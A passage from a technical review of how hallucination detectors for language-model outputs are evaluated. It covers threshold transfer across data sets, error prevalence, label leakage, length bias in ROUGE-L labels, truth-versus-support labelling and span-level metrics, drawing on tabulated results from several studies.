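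The test also suited the method. The smallest errors in counting were off by exactly 1, so one of the six altered versions was always the right answer. The same was true of about three in five of the wrong dates and a third of the wrong products. It's harder to know what to alter in ordinary text. "The tenant must give notice in writing" contains no number and could be wrong in several ways. Yeats and colleagues suggest that another language model could find the part to check, but they didn't try this. Their results also cover only ranking. In their plots, the normalised scores of correct answers line up across the three subjects, which suggests a common threshold could work, but they didn't measure its error rates.

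### When only the prevalence changes

A threshold can also become a bad choice when the share of unsupported sentences changes, even if supported and unsupported sentences each score as they did before. In subject A, the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes is 0.75 if half of the sentences are unsupported, but about 2.2 if only 10% are. This correction can't be worked out from the context, because the passages don't show how often the model departs from them.

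*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) shows how easy it is to confuse the two problems. Cherif tested six detectors on answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) to 50 questions from each of three data sets. The labels record whether an answer is right, not whether a passage supports it. The share of wrong answers was 2.5% on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science), 74% on Natural Questions (real search queries) and 93% on TruthfulQA. For each detector, Cherif chose the cut-off with the highest F1 score on one data set and applied it to all three. The table gives the average F1 across the six detectors, and the last row is for a detector that flags every answer.

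| Cut-off chosen on | F1 on ARC-Challenge | F1 on Natural Questions | F1 on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None (flag every answer) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

F1 depends heavily on the proportion of wrong answers in a data set, which could explain why a cut-off from TruthfulQA appears to work well on Natural Questions and fail completely on ARC-Challenge. The matrix could look much the same even if each detector's error rates were constant across data sets. A detector that flagged 80% of wrong answers and 65% of right ones on every data set would have F1 scores of 0.06, 0.79 and 0.87, close to the second and third rows. One that flagged 25% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones would have scores of 0.16, 0.39 and 0.40, close to the first row.

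Cherif also attributes the pattern mainly to prevalence, and concludes that each domain needs its own threshold. This may be good advice, although the matrix doesn't show that the scores shift. In the matrix, the cut-offs from Natural Questions and TruthfulQA were worse than flagging every answer on both of those data sets.

The AUROCs give better evidence of a shift. Of Cherif's 600 answers, 339 were wrong and 261 were right, and most of the right ones came from ARC-Challenge. An AUROC compares pairs of right and wrong answers, and when all the answers are pooled, about 87% of these pairs combine answers from different data sets. One detector, which checks each claim against retrieved evidence, had an AUROC of 0.61 on Natural Questions and 0.62 on TruthfulQA, but only 0.45 on the pooled answers. Its scores must have been higher for ARC-Challenge than for the other two data sets, even though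 nearly all the ARC-Challenge answers were right.

### One cut-off on eleven data sets

False-alarm and miss rates don't depend on how common unsupported claims are, so they give a cleaner test of a fixed threshold. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports both rates for LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 data sets, including RAGTruth. People labelled each of its 29,320 test claims, most of them single sentences, as supported or unsupported by a given document.

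Hobbs and Hinson sell a fact-checking engine that combines three commercial models. The results for one of those models alone, which they call Reader A, are more useful here. Reader A gives a probability that the document supports the claim, and they count anything below 0.5 as unsupported. The last column of the table is the AUROC estimated from the two error rates, assuming that scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

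| Data set | Type of text | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | news summaries of several sentences | 2.6% | 63.2% | 0.87 |
| AggreFact-XSum | one-sentence news summaries | 23.5% | 24.9% | 0.84 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | summaries of interviews | 2.3% | 52.9% | 0.91 |
| FactCheck-GPT | claims from chatbot answers | 21.3% | 16.1% | 0.90 |
| RAGTruth | answers, summaries and descriptions | 7.3% | 21.1% | 0.94 |
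| ExpertQA | answers to experts' questions | 29.9% | 48.7% | 0.65 |

The two sets of news summaries are a real case of the two-subject problem. Reader A separates supported from unsupported text about equally well on both, but the cut-off is in a different place relative to the scores. On the same assumption, it is 1.9 standard deviations above the mean suspicion score of supported text for AggreFact-CNN and only 0.7 above it for AggreFact-XSum. TofuEval-MediaSum and FactCheck-GPT differ in the same way. (AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so its miss rate could be about 13 percentage points higher or lower.)

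ExpertQA has a different problem, because the scores for supported and unsupported text overlap so much that no cut-off would work well. On the other ten data sets, the implied AUROC is at least 0.84. Reader A's ranking therefore transfers across data sets much better than its threshold, although Hobbs and Hinson can't rule out that Reader A was trained on the public test labels.

Combining three models didn't stabilise the error rates either. The full engine's false-alarm rate ranged from 4% to 39.5% and its miss rate from 7% to 42%, even though Hobbs and Hinson had chosen its rules and thresholds on the benchmark's development data.

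Context calibration probably wouldn't correct the difference between the two sets of news summaries. Both sets use news articles as the context, and the sentences within an article probably relate to each other in much the same way in both. The main difference is that the summaries in AggreFact-XSum paraphrase heavily. Supported summaries would therefore score differently in the two sets, while the context's own scores would stay about the same. None of these studies measured the summaries' scores and the context's scores on the same data, which would test this explanation. Irrelevant passages cause the opposite problem because they change the context's scores without changing the response.

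In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) give more direct evidence that wording matters. They tested five checkers on the development set of the same benchmark, again with a cut-off of 0.5, and grouped the claims by the share of their two-word sequences that also appear in the document. The checkers wrongly rejected more supported claims when the overlap was low and missed more unsupported claims when it was high. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. A threshold can therefore be too strict for one sentence and too lenient for another in the same answer, even though the context is the same.

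The checkers also differed in their balance of errors. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo passed 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones. Bespoke-7B, an open model trained for fact-checking, had nearly the reverse rates and the same average. Switching from one to the other at the same cut-off would therefore change the balance of errors without changing the headline average.

Labels can correct some of this. For each part of RAGTruth, Godbole and Jia took labelled outputs from one of the six models and chose the cut-off at which Bespoke-7B flagged the right share of claims. They then used that cut-off to estimate the share of unsupported claims in the other five models' outputs. Compared with the untuned cut-off, this reduced the average error from 14.4 to 3.4 percentage points in question answering and from 15.4 to 6.0 in data-to-text writing. On the two sets of news summaries,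 the untuned cut-off was already within about 4 points. So a threshold set on one model's outputs can work for another's if the task stays the same. But estimating the share of unsupported claims is easier than flagging the right ones, because false alarms and misses can cancel out in the estimate.

Papers that tune the threshold for each data set don't measure how well a single threshold works across data sets. *FactCG* (2025) describes a fact-checker whose threshold was tuned to two decimal places for each part of LLM-AggreFact, using labelled validation data, and leaves a unified threshold to future work.

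### When the ranking changes too

Changing the threshold cannot fix a score that ranks answers badly on a new task. *OpenHalDet* compares detectors on many tasks under the same conditions, although GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels. The table gives its AUROCs for answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The first three rows are averages over detectors that use the same kind of information. The rows below them show perplexity, which needs no labels, and SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled answers from the data set it is tested on.

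| Detector | RAGTruth | Summaries | Question answering | Code | Use of software tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text only | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Token probabilities | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Internal states | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The task usually made more difference than the type of detector. On RAGTruth, the three types had the same average score, but every detector scored lower on summaries than on question answering. Bouke's comparison of probabilities with and without the context also ranked sentences much better on some benchmarks than on others.

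The model that wrote the answers also matters. Asking a model whether its own answer is true gave an AUROC of 0.73 on RAGTruth for Llama-3.1-8B but 0.54 for Qwen3-14B, although the two scored almost the same on question answering (0.72 and 0.74). These figures measure ranking within each data set, not the performance of a threshold, and the trained detectors were not tested on data sets absent from their training.

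Even the direction of a score can change between data sets. Cherif found that three of the six detectors gave slightly higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones, and reversed those three. One was semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. Reversing it raised its AUROC on ARC-Challenge from 0.30 to 0.70. On TruthfulQA the reversed score had an AUROC of 0.45, so the original must have had about 0.55. Neither direction was right for both data sets, although the ARC-Challenge figure is based on only five wrong answers.

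Other benchmarks may contain reversals that are harder to see. *OpenHalDet*'s main table has more than 500 AUROCs, and dozens are within 0.03 of 0.5, but none is below it. Chance alone should have put some below 0.5. This suggests that someone reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way round, which requires labels.

The spectral detector in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* flags statements with high graph connectivity (the Fiedler value). The paper reports 88.75% accuracy, but only with a threshold tuned for each subject, so it's unclear how much the tuning contributed. Whether errors raise or lower the Fiedler value also depends on the model. Errors of meaning raised the average from 0.77 to 0.81 in GPT-2 but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B, where a detector that flags high values would miss nearly all of them.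 Calibrating the threshold on the context wouldn't help, because that moves the cut-off without changing which side of it is flagged.

### Trained detectors on new subjects

Training on labels establishes whether a high or low score indicates unsupported text, but only for the kind of data that was labelled. Belikova and Rykov conclude from their review that more supervision often makes a detector more accurate on familiar data but less portable to other data. Several experiments support this. For example, Lee and colleagues found that the directions separating right from wrong answers in different data sets are nearly perpendicular.

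Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested detectors based on individual neurons in five open models across six subjects: general knowledge, law, finance, school science, moral judgement and security flaws in code. For each answer, they recorded how strongly every neuron in the feed-forward layers (the parts of the network between the attention layers) contributed to the output. They then trained a classifier for each subject to predict wrong answers from a small set of neurons that it selects.

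Classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. AUROC fell for all five models, by 0.16 to 0.29. Law and science were the most closely related subjects, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722 when classifiers trained on one were tested on the other, while classifiers trained on code averaged 0.507 on other subjects. Because the classifiers ranked examples less accurately on new subjects, choosing a new threshold for each subject couldn't restore the lost accuracy.

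Some classifiers did much worse than guessing. For one model, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgement. Vaddi and Vaddi take such cases as a sign that neurons linked to errors in one subject are linked to correct answers in another. A simpler possible explanation is that the classifiers learned which answer the model gives too often, which could work well because several of the tasks have only two or three possible answers. If the model wrongly answers "yes" to many questions about code, neurons that are active when it answers "yes" will predict errors there, but "yes" may usually be right on the moral questions. Some test sets were also small, with as few as 26 examples.

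Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, report an even steeper fall. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small text classifier, on 21,000 examples from HaluEval, where it reached an F1 score of 0.915 and an AUROC of 0.977. The F1 score fell to 0.517 and the AUROC to 0.515 when they applied it without further training to SciFact, a set of biomedical claims paired with evidence from research abstracts.

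The classifier flagged nearly all of the 106 test claims, although only about 35% contradicted their evidence, so its threshold failed. Flagging every claim would give an F1 score of exactly 0.517, so the F1 score alone would make this look like a partial success. The AUROC shows that the classifier's ranking failed too. With so few claims, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from about 0.40 to 0.63, which still rules out anything close to 0.977.

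The change of subject may not be the main cause, because the errors also differ in kind. ChatGPT invented HaluEval's errors, while SciFact's are claims about published research that conflict with the evidence. In another experiment, Chundru and Biswas removed the supporting text from HaluEval's question-answering items, and the F1 score fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, so the classifier could recognise most of the false answers without comparing them with anything. That skill is of little use on claims from another source. For HaluEval's summaries, however, the same change lowered the F1 score from 0.96 to 0.73.

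How much new labels helped depended on the model. After training on only 484 labelled SciFact pairs, DeBERTa-v3 had an AUROC of 0.582, while PubMedBERT, a similar model pretrained on biomedical papers, reached 0.808. Training DeBERTa-v3 on 21,000 HaluEval examples before the SciFact pairs raised its AUROC only to 0.610, a much smaller gain than switching to PubMedBERT gave. Reader A, which ranked claims well on 10 of 11 data sets, is also a trained model, so the weakness may come from training a detector on one narrow source rather than from training itself.

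## How far the reported accuracy can be trusted

A detector can score well on a benchmark without detecting unsupported text. The prompt may give away the right answer, or the labels may correlate with something easier to measure, such as length. Even accurate labels may record whether an answer is true, while the detector is meant to judge whether the context supports it.

### Right answers in the prompt

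Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods on six data sets, running all of them on the open model Llama-3.3-70B and a few on eleven other models. In four of the data sets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the prompt contained both a right answer and a wrong one. If a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and lists "Canberra" as correct and "Sydney" as a hallucination, a detector that reads the model's hidden states only has to pick up whether the response matches the text marked as correct. This could work even if the model had no other information about Australia.

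One control measures how much the wording alone reveals which answer is right. It compares the weighted word counts of the right and wrong answers, without using anything from inside the model, and it reached 0.98 on HaluEval. Its definition is incomplete, because the formula gives one number for each pair of answers, with no explanation of how to score each answer separately.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, DRIFT, learns from labelled answers how hidden states change between layers. It had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval when the answers were in the prompt, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own responses. Having the answers in the prompt may not explain the whole difference, since a model's own errors also differ from those that ChatGPT invented for HaluEval.

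The table lists AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for the control and six of the methods. HaloScope looks for unusual patterns in the hidden states of unlabelled answers. Activation variance measures how much the hidden states differ across ten answers to the same question and passes the result to a trained probe.

| Method | Training labels | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
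| Text-only control | does not apply | 0.98 | 0.69 | not available | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | yes | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | yes | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| HaloScope | no | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | no | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Token probability | no | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that only SAPLMA and DRIFT consistently beat chance, and both need labels. The evidence comes mainly from HaluBench, where each averaged 0.879 over the twelve models. On TruthfulQA they were only 0.06 and 0.04 above the control. The control also scored 0.77 on HaluBench, although the paper's text gives about 0.50, so wording is a substantial clue to the labels there too.

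The results on RAGTruth are harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but the main table has one at 0.39 and activation variance at 0.78. The 0.78 may not be reliable, because the same method scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, which means it ranked answers backwards, and training should normally prevent a probe from doing that. The test set was also small. With 100 answers, about 31 of them in the smaller class, a detector that guesses at random could easily score from 0.38 to 0.62.

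Other studies have scored much higher on RAGTruth. Parchiev and colleagues' best trained probes reached 0.83 to 0.88, depending on the task, and Bouke's gap reached 0.745 without training. The near-chance scores are therefore weak evidence that RAGTruth's errors cannot be detected, though they suggest that several well-known label-free methods are fragile.

None of the 22 methods compares a response with its context, so the study doesn't test the context-based detectors directly. A leak of this kind would affect them too, because an answer in the prompt is part of the context. A detector that measured the distance between response and context would partly be comparing the response with the answer key.

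### How word-overlap labels reward length

Many question-answering benchmarks have no human labels for the answers a model gives. Researchers instead compare each answer with a short reference answer, often using ROUGE-L. If the answer has m words, the reference has n, and their longest common subsequence has L, then

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n).

A common rule labels any answer that scores below 0.3 against a reference answer as a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model answers with a 12-word sentence that names Jane Austen and gives the right year. This answer scores 2/13, or 0.15, so the rule labels it a hallucination. With a one-word reference, the rule rejects every correct answer of more than five words. It can also accept a wrong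 answer, since "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

The overlap rule often rejects correct answers. Janiak and colleagues had Mistral-7B answer questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, without giving it any passages. The rule accepted 7.8% of the answers, while GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, accepted 39.0%, so the rule rejected at least four fifths of the answers that the judge considered correct.

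A detector can do well with labels like these just by flagging long answers. The table gives AUROCs on NQ-Open with each kind of label. Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states of ten sampled answers vary.

| Score | Mistral-7B, overlap labels | Mistral-7B, judge labels | Llama-3.1-8B, overlap labels | Llama-3.1-8B, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |
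| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |

With overlap labels, answer length beats all three detectors on both models. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy is the best of the four and length is well behind it.

Janiak and colleagues report falls of 45.9% for perplexity and 30.4% for Eigenscore on Mistral-7B, but they calculate these percentages from the lower score. As percentages of the original scores, the falls are 31% and 23%. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so it may be more useful to compare each fall with the method's original advantage over guessing. Perplexity lost about three quarters of that advantage and Eigenscore lost just over half. These are among the worst cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC of perplexity over three data sets rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725.

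It may seem strange that bad labels can raise a score, because random mistakes lower it. Suppose a share α of the answers labelled as errors are actually correct, and a share β of those labelled as correct are actually errors. If the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

With 10% of each group mislabelled, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear to have 0.82. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, also found that label noise hinders detection on RAG benchmarks. But ROUGE-L's errors depend on length, and so do many detectors' scores. The correlation between Eigenscore and answer length was 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 for Mistral-7B. In another test, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral-7B's answers, which adds no information.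 The AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

The judge's labels are better than ROUGE-L's, but not perfect. Three people checked 200 of Mistral-7B's answers and agreed with 74% of the judge's "wrong" labels and 40% of ROUGE-L's. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so these figures don't measure how often either method is right on ordinary answers.

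Li, Magesh and Veeravalli used the same cut-off of 0.3 to decide which answers were correct, so their average AUROC of 0.894 may partly reflect length. The human labels in RAGTruth don't have this problem.

### Length as a baseline

Length still helps somewhat to identify wrong answers when the labels are better, because wrong answers tend to be longer. Janiak and colleagues also gave the models five examples of short answers and used the judge's labels. For Mistral-7B, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 over the three data sets, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy, 0.694 for Eigenscore and 0.635 for perplexity. For Llama-3.1-8B, average length had a mean AUROC of 0.721, and all three detectors scored higher, from 0.746 to 0.784.

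Answer length rivals some elaborate detectors, but others are still useful. The prompts asked for answers as brief as possible, so a long answer may mean that the model didn't know. The same pattern might not hold for summaries or long explanations.

In Bouke's tests on RAGTruth, sentence length had an AUROC of about 0.55, so it can't explain the gap's 0.745. Answer length could explain more of the 0.814 the detector scored when it ranked whole answers by their lowest sentence gap. An answer with more sentences has more chances to contain an error, and its lowest gap will tend to be lower even if it contains none. The number of sentences would be a useful baseline for that test.

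### Labels for truth and labels for support

Even a better judge needs a definition of hallucination. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues compare two rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if it includes any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual rule, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or includes a specific claim that is false. The table applies both rules to a question about the capital of France, with "Paris" as the reference.

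| Answer | Faithfulness rule | Factual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | passes | passes |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine | hallucination | passes |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | hallucination | hallucination |
| Lyon | hallucination | hallucination |

The rules differ only on the second answer, but answers like it are common. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a person labelled each one by the factual rule. A second person labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 90%. Valjakka and colleagues then gave GPT-5-mini two short prompts, one for each rule. Of the answers that the first person had judged factually correct, it flagged 53% with the faithfulness prompt and 12% with the factual prompt. The two prompts led to different labels for 30% of all answers.

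The faithfulness prompt seems to flag correct answers mainly because they add true material that the reference doesn't contain. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from a set of answers, the share of correct answers it flagged fell from 53% to 23%. An entailment model flagged 94% of correct answers at its standard cut-off, because a one-word reference entails almost nothing.

The reference in this study is a short model answer, not a retrieved document, and Valjakka and colleagues say that faithfulness is often the right aim for RAG and summaries. A context-based detector is supposed to flag true statements that the context doesn't support, but a benchmark with factual labels counts those flags as false alarms.

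Suppose a system gives 100 answers. The passages fully support 60 of them, another 20 add a true fact that isn't in the passages, and the last 20 add a false one. A perfect detector of unsupported text flags the 40 answers with additions. If the labels record only whether each answer is factually correct, half of these flags count as errors, the false-alarm rate is 25% and the AUROC is 0.875. A detector that flagged only the false additions would get a perfect score on these labels, even though it missed half of the unsupported answers.

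Annotators judged at least a quarter of the unsupported spans in RAGTruth's question-answering outputs to be probably true. A context-based detector should flag all of these spans, but factual labels would count its flags on the true ones as false alarms. Factual labels also count a miss when the detector rightly passes an answer that repeats an error in the passages.

Using factual labels could distort comparisons between detectors. Scores based on a model's uncertainty may appear more accurate with these labels, because a model can be confident about a true fact that it remembers.

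Asking a judge for faithfulness labels doesn't fully solve the problem, since judges interpret the instruction differently. With the same faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the factually correct answers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 17%. With the factual prompt, the figures were much closer, at 15% and 11%. A benchmark's results could therefore vary greatly depending on which of these judges supplied its faithfulness labels.

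Judges were also less reliable on longer answers. With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. None of the answers was longer than 128 tokens, although many RAG answers are.

### Units and metrics

People who agree that a sentence contains an error may still mark different parts of it. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotations cover characters, words, entities or sentences, each with its own metric.

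For example, in the restaurant description that wrongly lists "takeout and delivery", an annotator might mark "and delivery" (12 characters, including the space) while a detector flags only "delivery" (8 characters).

| Metric | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact match between spans | 0 |
| Shared characters divided by all characters marked by either | 0.67 |
| F1 score over characters | 0.80 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1 |
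| Whether the right sentence was flagged | 1 |

Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, which counts a flagged span as correct only if it lies entirely inside an annotated one. If the detector flagged "and delivery" and the annotator marked only "delivery", this score would fall to 0, while the two character-based scores would stay the same.

Belikova and Rykov tested how much these choices matter using 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, a data set in which several people marked each answer. They treated one person's marks as a detector's output and compared them with everyone else's. When the reference was the text that most of the others had marked, the average exact-match score was 0.288 and Span Coverage F1 was 0.410. When the reference was all the text that anyone else had marked, exact match fell to 0.071 and Span Coverage F1 rose to 0.750.

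The share of characters in common with the majority's marks was 0.561, so a score of 0.5 on this measure might be close to what a careful person would achieve. But a high Span Coverage F1 can mean very little. Belikova and Rykov showed that flagging a single character inside each annotated span gives a perfect score, although it covers only 3.1% of the marked text on average. They recommend reporting the metric with a measure of overlap.

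The unit matters for AUROC too. On RAGTruth, CORTEX reached 0.937 for tokens, while Bouke's gap reached 0.745 for sentences and 0.814 for whole answers. These figures don't show how much better CORTEX is, because finding a suspicious token, a suspicious sentence and a suspicious answer are different tasks. (CORTEX's figure also covers only question answering.)

### Measurements that are usually missing

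Anyone who wants to use a label-free detector needs to know its false-alarm and miss rates at a threshold fixed before the test. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compare methods only by AUROC, and Janiak and colleagues report only AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. Villani and colleagues also use AUROC, and they build their reference from the same answers they test. Sinha used labelled hallucinations to set a threshold in advance, and reported the false alarms. Belikova and Rykov recommend that researchers state in every comparison where the supervision came from, how they calibrated the detector and how they combined its scores.

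Many tests also don't reflect how often errors naturally occur. Four of the six data sets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Janiak and colleagues kept the natural error rates, but these were between 29% and 82% by the judge's labels, because small models were answering from memory. The rate is only 4.4% for GPT-4's answers to RAGTruth's questions, so precision measured in these tests would be much too high an estimate for those answers.

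Much of the evidence also comes from short answers. Janiak and colleagues asked for answers that were as brief as possible, and the median answer in each of Villani and colleagues' data sets had between 4 and 15 tokens. RAGTruth, with its much longer responses, is an important exception. Long contexts are also undertested. Chen and colleagues' RAG benchmark, TRIVIA+, includes the longest contexts in the literature. It could help test thresholds set from the context, because a longer context supplies more sentences for the reference distribution. In their tests, a basic judge model was competitive with more elaborate detectors.

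These studies provide little evidence about the outputs of current frontier models. RAGTruth's answers date from 2023, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Janiak and colleagues used two models of 7 and 8 billion. Valjakka and colleagues used much stronger models, but only as judges. Detectors that need the writing model's hidden states or attention can't run on a closed model, but sentence distances and the gap can still be computed. Testing them on newer outputs would mainly require people to check enough answers to find the errors.
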